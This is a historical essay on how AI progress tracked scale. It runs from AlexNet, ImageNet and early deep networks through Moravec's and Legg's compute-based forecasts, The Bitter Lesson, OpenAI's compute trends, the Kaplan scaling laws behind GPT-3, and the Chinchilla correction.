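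Lee's advice was good. The performance of shallow and deep networks on thumbnails was a poor guide to how they would compare on a million full-sized photographs, just as Banko and Brill's algorithms ranked differently at a million words and at a billion. The same paper contained good evidence for larger networks, but in 2010 its misleading evidence about depth attracted the attention.

### A billion connections

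The largest network of the period came from a collaboration between Stanford and Google. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) suspected that earlier networks had learned only simple features, such as edges, because researchers had shrunk their models and data sets to keep training times reasonable. They built a network with nine layers and a billion parameters, about a hundred times as many parameters as other large networks had. They trained it on ten million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos, which took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores in total.

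One neuron in the trained network responded strongly to faces, although the training images had no labels. Used alone as a face detector, it was right 81.7% of the time, on a test where always answering "no face" would score 64.8%. Other neurons responded to human bodies and to cats. When the group removed every image with a detectable face from the training data, the best neuron scored only 72.5%.

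The result more directly relevant to AlexNet came from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Le and colleagues added a classifier on top of the network and trained the whole system on labelled images for a week, using 2,000 machines. They did this both with layers pretrained on unlabelled images and with layers starting from random values.

| ImageNet version | Best earlier accuracy | Large network, no pretraining | Large network, with pretraining |
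|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 categories, 9 million images | 16.7% | 16.1% | 19.2% |
| About 20,000 categories, 16 million images | 9.3% | 13.6% | 15.8% |

On the larger version, two-thirds of the improvement over the earlier record came without pretraining, while on the smaller version the network needed pretraining to beat the record at all. A reader in the summer of 2012 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining still helped but accounted for a smaller share of the improvement as the labelled data grew. However, two data sets aren't enough to establish such a trend, and the earlier records came from different methods.

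Le and colleagues also reported ImageNet scores for only one size of network, so nobody could tell how much of the gain came from the network's billion parameters, about 17 times as many as AlexNet would have.

### A data set that looked too large

Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet project at Princeton in 2007. She had previously built a collection of 9,000 images in 101 categories and noticed that vision programs tended to do better with larger and more varied training sets. An estimate that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of objects led her to aim for a nearly complete inventory. She took 22,000 categories from a database of English words and searched the web for pictures of each.

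Understanding AI recounts from Li's memoir that a mentor told her, "I think you've taken this idea way too far," and advised her to grow with her field instead of leaping ahead of it. Many people doubted that the algorithms of the day could benefit from so many images. Li and her student Jia Deng also calculated that labelling the images with undergraduates' help would take more than 18 years. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, cut this to two years. Three people checked each of the 14 million images.

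When Li's group presented ImageNet in 2009, the conference gave it a poster session rather than a talk. To attract more interest, Li turned part of ImageNet into an annual contest with 1,000 categories. Eleven teams entered in 2010. The winner used support vector machines, a well-established type of classifier, and improved only slightly on existing work. The 2011 winner used the same type of classifier and barely improved on the 2010 result. Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

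Her reasoning was sound, but she had no learning curve to support it, only her experience with a much smaller collection. For two years, the contest results seemed to show that a huge labelled data set made little difference, but something other than data was limiting the entrants. Hestness and colleagues later found the same thing in speech recognition, where a small network stopped improving with more audio while larger ones continued to benefit.

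### AlexNet's design and margin

Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the contest in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes their network, which has eight layers with adjustable parameters. The first five are convolutional, so each filter scans the whole image, and the last three connect every neuron to every neuron in the layer before. The network takes in an image of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

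The network was too big to train within the 3 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics card, so Krizhevsky and his coauthors put half the filters on each of two cards, which exchanged results only at certain layers. Training on 1.2 million images took five to six days. The team used two ordinary video game cards, whereas Le and colleagues had used 2,000 machines.

AlexNet's type of neuron helped make its larger size possible. The output of older neurons levels off for large inputs, which slows learning. AlexNet's neurons output the input itself if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a test on small images, a network with these neurons reached a given training error six times faster than one with the older kind, and the team wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older neurons.

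Other choices reduced memorisation, a serious problem for a network with 60 million parameters, or 50 per training image. The team trained on random crops and mirror images of the photographs and varied their colours. It also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step so that no neuron can rely on particular others. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

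The contest counted an answer as correct if the right category was among a program's five best guesses. A variant of AlexNet had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. In October 2012 Krizhevsky presented the results at a conference in Florence. Yann LeCun, who had developed convolutional networks for reading digits two decades earlier, stood up and called the results a turning point for computer vision.

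Two comparisons help show how much of AlexNet's margin came from size. Understanding AI points out that AlexNet differs little in structure from LeCun's networks of the 1990s but has 60 million parameters, where a 1998 version had 60,000. The AlexNet team tested size more directly, but over a much smaller difference. A network with about half as many filters, trained on one card, had a top-five error 1.2 percentage points higher. Removing a step that balanced the strength of neighbouring filters also raised the error by 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarised small regions raised it by 0.3.

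None of these comes close to the gap of nearly 11 points between AlexNet and the runner-up. Most of the gap therefore probably came from what AlexNet shared with its smaller variants, which was a deep network that learned all its features from a million labelled photographs. Nobody could train such a network until there were fast graphics processors and a data set like ImageNet, but new neurons and dropout also helped the network use the added computing power and data.

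### What the evidence supported before October 2012

The trends published before the contest suggested that scaling up would help. Bigger networks recognized digits more accurately, models with more features classified thumbnails better, and graphics processors greatly sped up both. Networks and datasets also still had plenty of room to grow. AlexNet had five times as many parameters as the largest of Cireşan's plain networks, and ImageNet had 20 times as many training images as MNIST.

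These results gave researchers a reason to try a network as large as AlexNet, but no way to estimate that it would remove about 40% of the errors. Cireşan and colleagues had covered a ninefold range of network sizes, but on black-and-white digits, where the error was already below half a percent. Coates and colleagues had covered a wider range, but only for a single layer of features learned from unlabelled images. Extrapolating to the contest would have required a curve of error on large photographs against the size of a convolutional network, and apparently nobody had published one.

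Sceptics also had evidence. Other methods had made small gains in the contest for two years, and a single layer of clusters had just beaten the best deep networks on a popular test. Many vision researchers also considered such a trend irrelevant to their field. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so offered no insight into how to design a vision system. They write that most researchers at the time assumed people had to design such systems by hand.

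In September 2012, someone who weighed this evidence fairly might have given a large convolutional network a good chance of winning, mainly because Cireşan's networks had already won four smaller contests. The size of the victory would still have been a surprise. It was much easier to predict what would come next, because the AlexNet team had tested its network at more than one size on the ImageNet photographs. The team wrote that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available".

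### Why layer-wise pretraining disappeared

The 2012 slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describe the network as "entirely supervised", with all its filters starting as random noise. It did not use layer-wise pretraining, even though Hinton had done much to promote that method.

Pretraining had served two purposes, and by 2012 there were simpler ways to achieve both. It helped the lower layers of a deep network learn useful features, which they could now learn without it thanks to the new neurons and much more computation. If Erhan and colleagues were right that pretraining acted as a regulariser, it also limited memorisation. AlexNet limited memorisation with dropout, altered copies of its images and over a million labels. Later experiments found that layer-wise pretraining added little to supervised training once networks used suitable neurons.

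Erhan's group had expected the benefit of pretraining to survive any amount of labelled data, but had tested this only on digits, with the older kind of neuron and at most 1,200 neurons per layer. Its comparison was accurate for networks of that size and amount of training, but the group mistakenly treated the failure of deep networks without pretraining as inherent to deep networks. In their prologue, the AlexNet team describe the same mistake across the field. Many researchers had concluded that training a deep network from random values was too hard, when it needed far more labelled data and computation.

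Pretraining on unlabelled data did return a few years later in language models, but those models train all their layers at once.

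## Forecasts drawn from the growth of computing power

None of the learning curves published before AlexNet came with a date. Another group of forecasts from the same decades had dates but no learning curves. The method behind them has three steps:

1. Extend the falling price of computation into the future.
2. Estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to do the work of a human brain.
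3. Find the year in which a machine that fast will cost some affordable amount.

### Moravec's arithmetic

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec made the best-known forecasts of this kind. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, Moravec (1976) compared the brain with the PDP-10, then the usual computer in AI laboratories. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds to apply one simple operation, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to an image of a million points. Moravec estimated that human vision handles ten images a second and applies about a thousand such operations to each, so the PDP-10 was 1.6 million times too slow to match it. His cruder estimate for the whole brain, based on 40 billion neurons that can each switch a thousand times a second, also made the PDP-10 roughly a million times too slow.

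The price of electronics had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. Moravec expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, because microprocessors were opening a mass market, and then another tenfold. In 1976 a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. He expected the same sum to buy the equivalent of a million of them in ten years, which he thought would match a person.

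Moravec based his later estimates on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) calculated that the retina detects edges and movements at a million points, ten times a second. Vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had scaled up by number of neurons instead of volume and got 10¹³.

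| Year of forecast | Brain, operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 10¹² | $1 million of linked processors | about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | before 2030 |

The forecast date moved by more than 40 years between the first row and the last. The brain estimate had risen a hundredfold and the price considered affordable had fallen a thousandfold. At a tenfold improvement every five years, those two changes account for 25 years of the shift. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he had first imagined an Apollo-scale effort, but by the mid-1980s no longer expected anyone to dedicate even a supercomputer to AI. Owners of such machines had more valuable uses for them than imitating one person, so he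 waited for the price to fall to that of a home computer.

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the forecast date by only five years. The growth rate matters more. In 1998 a typical AI program had about 500 million instructions a second available, and Moravec's target was 200,000 times that. Closing the gap requires about 17.6 doublings, which would take about 18 years at one a year and 35 years at one every two years.

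Moravec also attributed AI's limited achievements by 1990 to a lack of computing power. Computers had become much more powerful since 1960, but AI researchers had moved to cheaper machines as their budgets shrank, so a typical program still ran at about a million instructions a second. After 1990 the available power doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer cars along roads. He listed what robot vision could do at each level of computing power, from following a white line at a million instructions a second to following a road at 100 million. This list is the closest he came to a scaling trend, but the programs at each level were different and he gave no error rates, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from faster hardware.

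### Legg's dates

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, put more weight on algorithms. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) summarised a talk in which Legg said he expected the early 2020s to bring desktop computers capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, supercomputers capable of 10¹⁸, powerful learning algorithms and a fairly good understanding of how the brain learns from reward. He did not expect a practical theory of how to make the resulting machines safe.

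Two months later Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave a probability distribution for when AI would reach roughly human level. The most likely year was 2025, the mean was 2028, and he was 90% confident that it would happen between 2018 and 2036. He had been predicting 2025 for a decade. He thought computing power was no longer likely to be the obstacle, and guessed that within ten years deep belief networks (networks pretrained one layer at a time) and related methods could do the job of the brain's cortex.

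In the comments, Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be so confident when other well-informed people disagreed, including the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect. In an interview around 2011 he gave a wider range, with a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. At the end of that year he kept his main forecast and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned.

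### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The hardware forecasts have been largely accurate. Moravec reported that by 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10¹³ operations a second and cost about $6 million. This met his 1988 forecast for a supercomputer six years early. Graphics cards for less than $1,000 now exceed 10¹⁴ operations a second, at least in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Legg expected the fastest supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020, and one did in 2022. He also forecast 10²⁰ before 2030, which is harder to check because he was counting high-precision arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, so together they would exceed Legg's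 figure more than tenfold.

Moravec was also right about some of the software. He expected large computers to train programs on huge data sets and developers to copy the results to many smaller machines, which is how companies now distribute AI models. He compared progress to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching theorem proving and chess, and would cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. Programs now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, while robots remain much clumsier than people. His prediction about social interaction was less accurate, since chatbots became fluent in conversation long before robots could tidy a kitchen.

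Neither man's main prediction has come true yet. Many desktop computers now reach Moravec's target speed, but they do not run humanlike robots. Legg's most likely year has passed, though most of the years in his range have not. The proto-AGI he predicted was also late. The nearest match was probably DeepMind's Gato in 2022, a single network that played video games, described pictures, chatted and moved a robot arm, but did not process sound. Legg has hardly changed his dates. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives even odds that by 2028 a system will be able to do the mental tasks most people typically do, with the full range of human thought following three to six years later.

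### Do algorithms follow hardware?

These forecasts assume that once the hardware is fast enough, someone will soon find the right program. Moravec defended this assumption with an analogy to flight. He argued that building an aircraft with a weak engine is extremely difficult, but "with enough power anything will fly", and engineers can refine the wings once they have something in the air.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, disagreed in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He saw no guarantee that current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he suspected that existing computers would be enough if somebody programmed them well. He also pointed out that, by Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could do everything human vision does to a single image in 160,000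 seconds, or just under two days, so if speed were the only thing missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision running slowly.

This is a strong objection to the claim that researchers already had the right program, but it is weaker against programs that learn. At two days an image, one pass through a million training images would take about 5,000 years, so nobody could have discovered by trial that such a program worked. Moravec argued more convincingly that more computing power would let researchers compare impractical schemes by experiment and improve the promising ones. Legg likewise called computing power a tool for finding algorithms, and added that it lets the algorithms be less efficient. McCarthy partly agreed, writing that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power.

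The deep networks of 2010 to 2012 support the argument about experiments, because researchers needed long training runs on graphics processors to show that such networks could be trained without layer-wise pretraining. The same episode shows that an advance can come years after the necessary computing power exists. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the training compute of well-known systems, gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations for AlexNet. Virginia Tech's machine could in principle have performed that many in about 14 hours in 2004. AlexNet came eight years later, after ImageNet and cheap graphics processors had appeared.

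The method also leaves out the computation needed for learning. A brain running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second performs about 10²³ in its first 30 years. According to Epoch AI, xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 5,000 times as many, to train its 2025 model Grok 4. A machine as powerful as a brain may therefore be able to run a capable program long before anyone can afford to train one. But a program much more efficient than the brain, of the kind McCarthy hoped for, would need less hardware than Moravec assumed, so capable programs could arrive before or after his date.

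### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, claimed in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge by a large margin. Researchers tend to work as if the available computation were fixed. Building in what they know about a task helps at first, but progress levels off. Meanwhile the price of computation keeps falling, and eventually a simpler method that can use the extra computation does better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

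He gave four examples. Chess programs won through large-scale search, and Go programs combined such search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, neural networks that learned their own features replaced methods designed by hand to detect edges and shapes.

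Sutton gave no measurements and published his essay after the successes it described, so it was not an early sign of any of them. He also chose cases in which more computation had led to better results. N-gram models were general and kept improving with more text, but a different kind of model overtook them. The advice to use methods that scale is therefore hard to apply in advance, because a researcher must know which general method will keep improving.

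The roboticist Rodney Brooks responded within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that human knowledge had moved to a different part of the system. People design a convolutional network to recognise an object anywhere in the picture, and learning this from examples would take many times more computation. People also choose the training procedure and collect and label the images. In his view, a comparison that ignores this work makes learning look more automatic than it is.

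Brooks is right about AlexNet, which depended on all of these. However, Sutton accepted convolution as one of the few things worth building in, and within two years networks with much less built-in structure matched convolutional ones when they had enough training images. Designing a general learner also takes a different kind of knowledge from writing rules about edges or grammar, since one design can serve many tasks. Brooks also warned that most universities could no longer afford the cost of training, that chips were improving more slowly, and that this was not sustainable. Training is still too expensive for most universities, but whether it is sustainable depends on how much companies are willing to spend.

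### "AI and Compute" and the slower trend since

OpenAI had measured that spending indirectly in May 2018 by estimating how many operations went into training well-known systems. It either counted the operations in the network or multiplied the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of that speed actually used, typically a third. The two methods agreed to within about 10% for AlexNet.

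OpenAI found that the training compute of the largest systems had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase. The first version of the analysis, which AI Impacts quoted, gave doubling times of 3.5 months for training compute and 18 months for chips, but OpenAI later corrected both. Most of the growth came from spending more to use more chips at once. An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

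This trend tracked an input, not how much better the systems had become. It was also very expensive. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth astoundingly fast and examined what would happen if it continued. Doubling every 3.4 months means growing 11.5-fold a year. If the price of computation halves every two years, the cost still rises about eightfold a year. OpenAI thought the chips for the largest runs cost a few million dollars to buy. At that rate, a cost of $5 million in 2018 would pass $1 trillion in 2024, which was about OpenAI's estimate of the world's annual hardware budget.

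Some people inferred that the growth was about to end. OpenAI said only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. The growth slowed almost immediately. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found less than one doubling in the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten.

But the growth continued, with a doubling time of 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. For AI models since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year, mostly from higher spending. Its November 2026 figure for leading language models since 2020 is five times a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. Over eight years, doubling every 5.2 months produces an increase of about 400,000-fold, compared with 300-million-fold at the 2018 rate of 3.4 months. People who expected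 costs to end the 2018 rate were right, but growth remained much faster than the earlier doubling every two years.

Money remains the main limit on growth in training compute. The cost of training a leading model grows 3.5-fold each year, and a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, which together account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but Epoch AI expects run length to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Annual investment in AI infrastructure is now approaching $1 trillion, OpenAI's 2018 figure for all hardware spending worldwide.

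Epoch AI suggests on its dashboard that these trends will continue through 2030, but its other figures make that look optimistic for training compute. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing by a factor of only 2.5 a year. The top developers can outpace that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI argues that within a few years that share could become so large that their growth depends on total chip production, and keeping the current pace would then require dramatic economic changes.

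## Scaling laws for language models and the bet on GPT-3

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups measured how much deep networks improve with scale, first studying data alone and then data, network size and compute together. OpenAI's use of these results to plan its language model GPT-3 is probably the clearest case of a developer acting on a published scaling trend.

### Learning curves across four kinds of task

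Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu used roughly 50 years' worth of graphics-processor time to produce their curves. They tested translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task, they trained a leading network design on subsets of the data, each roughly twice the size of the last, and searched for the network size that did best on each subset. Each point on the final curve therefore comes from a network with enough capacity for that amount of data.

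This changed the slopes substantially. In translation, two networks of fixed size had exponents of 0.30 and 0.36, not far below the 1/2 that simple theory suggests, but both curves flattened as the networks ran out of capacity. The curve through the best network at each data size had an exponent of only about 0.128 but kept falling for longer. A fit to a single small network would have overestimated both how fast error falls with more data and the level at which it stops falling.

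Language modelling gave the most regular results. Three different designs for predicting words had scaling exponents within about 1% of each other, and networks that predicted single characters had a somewhat larger exponent, about 0.094.

Hestness and colleagues proposed that learning curves on real tasks have three stages:

1. With very little data, the network does no better than guessing. On ImageNet this lasted until there were about 25 images per category.
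2. The error then falls as a power law.
3. Eventually the curve flattens at the error floor. None of the four tasks had reached this stage, and the group had seen it only in toy problems.

A curve can thus be flat at the beginning as well as at the end, and a researcher with a small data set could easily mistake the early flat part for the final one.

Network size also mattered in Sun and colleagues' vision experiments. Replacing ImageNet with 300 million images raised the object-detection score by 3 points for a network with 152 layers, but by only 1.87 for one with 50. Another group had already trained on 100 million pictures from the photo site Flickr and seen detection performance level off. Sun and colleagues suspected that the other group's networks, AlexNet and a similar design, had been too small to benefit. An algorithm had produced Sun and colleagues' own labels, and about 20% were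 wrong, yet more images still helped. Four passes through the data took two months on 50 graphics processors, which left no time to tune the training settings, so they thought the benefit of more data was larger than their curve showed.

### One formula for data and network size

If a small network wastes extra data and a small data set wastes a bigger network, a useful formula has to include both. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, proposed

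error = a·n^(−α) + b·m^(−β) + c

where n is the number of training examples, m is the number of parameters and c is the floor. When n is very large the first term vanishes, and the error settles at b·m^(−β) + c, which a bigger network can still reduce. They added a correction for the stage at which a network is only guessing.

They then tried to predict how large networks would perform from the results of small ones. On ImageNet, they fitted the formula using networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the images. Its predictions for all the larger combinations of network and dataset size were off by 4.5% on average, and by 0.5% on a collection of Wikipedia text.

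The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute. With a fixed number of passes through the data, compute is proportional to m × n, and the error is lowest when

α·a·n^(−α) = β·b·m^(−β)

At that point, a 1% increase in the data reduces the error by the same amount as a 1% increase in the parameters. If α and β are equal, data and parameters should grow at the same rate. Rosenfeld and colleagues derived this condition in 2019, but their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

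### OpenAI's power laws

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported the measurements that mattered for GPT-3. The paper studied Transformers, a network design from 2017 in which each token can draw information directly from any earlier token in the passage. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. These parameter counts exclude the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them.

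Three formulas summarise the results:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the test loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in petaflop/s-days, a unit of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Each formula applies when the other inputs are not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. None of the formulas has an error floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew there must be one, since nobody can predict text perfectly, but saw no sign of it in their data.

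The shape of the network hardly mattered. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. The type of network mattered more. LSTMs, an older design that Hestness and colleagues had used, predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as Transformers but fell behind on later ones. Transformers were better at using distant context, which n-gram models could hardly use.

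### A worked prediction

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. For the largest model that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, the first formula gives

(8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 ≈ 2.30

and for a model of GPT-3's size it gives 1.60. A loss of 2.30 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens, because e^2.30 is about 10. At 1.60 the choice is among five.

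The figure of 1.60 assumes unlimited data, so it is too low. Kaplan and colleagues also had a formula for a model short of both parameters and data:

L = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095

With GPT-3's numbers, this formula gives a loss of 1.73. At six operations per parameter per token, GPT-3's training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or 3,650 petaflop/s-days, and the compute formula gives a similar loss of 1.76. In early 2020, a reader who knew OpenAI's plans could therefore have predicted a loss of about 1.75 on similar text.

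The extrapolation to GPT-3 was much longer than the Bell Laboratories group's, which had extended its digit curves by a factor of five. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters as the largest model measured and 13 times as much training text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that the trend continued over another hundredfold increase in compute with only small deviations.

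Kaplan and colleagues had estimated where their formulas would have to fail. They recommended increasing data slowly as compute grew, so at some point the compute formula would predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed for that amount of text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.7, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used more than a third of that compute, so OpenAI was extrapolating quite close to a point where its own researchers expected the formulas to fail.

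Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They noted that models' abilities might change suddenly even while the loss fell smoothly.

### Who had already committed

Companies had started building bigger language models before anyone published these formulas. OpenAI's first GPT had about 100 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-2 had 1.5 billion in 2019. Nvidia, Google and Microsoft followed with models of 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in July 2019, six months before the scaling paper, and provided the computer cluster used to train GPT-3.

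All ten people who wrote the scaling paper also worked on GPT-3, including Jared Kaplan, a physicist from Johns Hopkins University, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three developers, was also on the GPT-3 team. The two papers appeared four months apart, so the projects must have overlapped. The formulas were more a part of OpenAI's preparation for GPT-3 than an independent forecast. Still, OpenAI published them before the GPT-3 paper, and anyone could have checked them.

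Brown and colleagues quote a group that looked at the same run of models and drew the opposite conclusion, that scaling up hardware and data was "not the path forward". Doubling the size from 8 to 17 billion parameters had added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Even at 1.5 points per doubling, going from 17 to 175 billion parameters would have added about 5 points. GPT-3, at that larger size, gained 8 with no examples in its prompt and 18 with examples.

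### What GPT-3 could do

Language models before GPT-3 usually needed thousands of labelled examples and further training for each new task. Brown and colleagues instead described the task in the prompt, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, and let the model continue the text, with no change to its parameters. This is called few-shot learning, or zero-shot if the prompt contains no examples. The table compares GPT-3's accuracy with the best earlier results, most of which came from systems trained specifically for the task.

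| Test | Best earlier result | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.0% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 68.0% | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| HellaSwag (most plausible continuation) | 85.6% | 78.9% | 79.3% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 44.5% | 14.6% | 29.9% |

GPT-2 had scored only 4% on Natural Questions. GPT-3 used nearly the same design, so most of the improvement came from scale. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens. Average accuracy over 42 tests rose steadily with size, and faster when the prompt included examples. On LAMBADA, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by 10. The loss formulas had not predicted this, and some other abilities seemed to appear abruptly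 as models grew.

GPT-3 remained weak at judging whether one sentence follows from another and at some kinds of reading comprehension. A bug had left some test material in the training data, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues judged the effect small on most tests and marked or dropped the results they doubted.

People reacted to GPT-3 in 2020 with both surprise and irritation. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called its few-shot behaviour surprising and mostly absent in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3, reports that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well beyond GPT-3. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought the hype had gone too far.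 The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published examples of GPT-3 making elementary mistakes about the physical world.

The formulas of January 2020 meet the conditions for an early sign much better than anything published before AlexNet. They related loss to the right input, on the right kind of network and over a wide range, and the advance came mainly from increasing that input. They predicted the loss well, but people still had to guess how useful a model with that loss would be.

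### The Chinchilla correction

GPT-3 performed as the trend predicted, but the same compute could have produced a better model. Kaplan and colleagues had written that "big models may be more important than big data". They had concluded that, as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text as only C^0.27. By their account, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about five times larger, train it on about twice as much text, and stop while the loss was still about 10% above its final level.

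This seems to contradict their own formulas, where the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the apparent contradiction and explains that larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

Developers followed the advice. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, the same amount as GPT-3. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to train models of many sizes with the same compute budget, find the one with the lowest loss, and repeat this for larger budgets. They found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate.

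| With 100 times the compute | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Advice of 2020 | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
| Advice of 2022 | 10 times as many | 10 times as many |

To test the new rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
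| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both of the others on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points above Gopher. A smaller model also takes less compute to run, as *EfficientLLM* (2025) notes, and Chinchilla needs about a quarter as many operations per token as Gopher. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of GPT-3's compute would have been a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens of text.

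Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments in each training step, which developers reduce on a schedule during a run. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used one schedule, set for long runs, and measured the loss at points along the way. A run scheduled to end at one of those points would have reached a lower loss, so this method underestimated how well short runs could do. Later analyses gave more weight to other causes, including that Kaplan and colleagues didn't count embedding parameters, which make up a large share of very small models.

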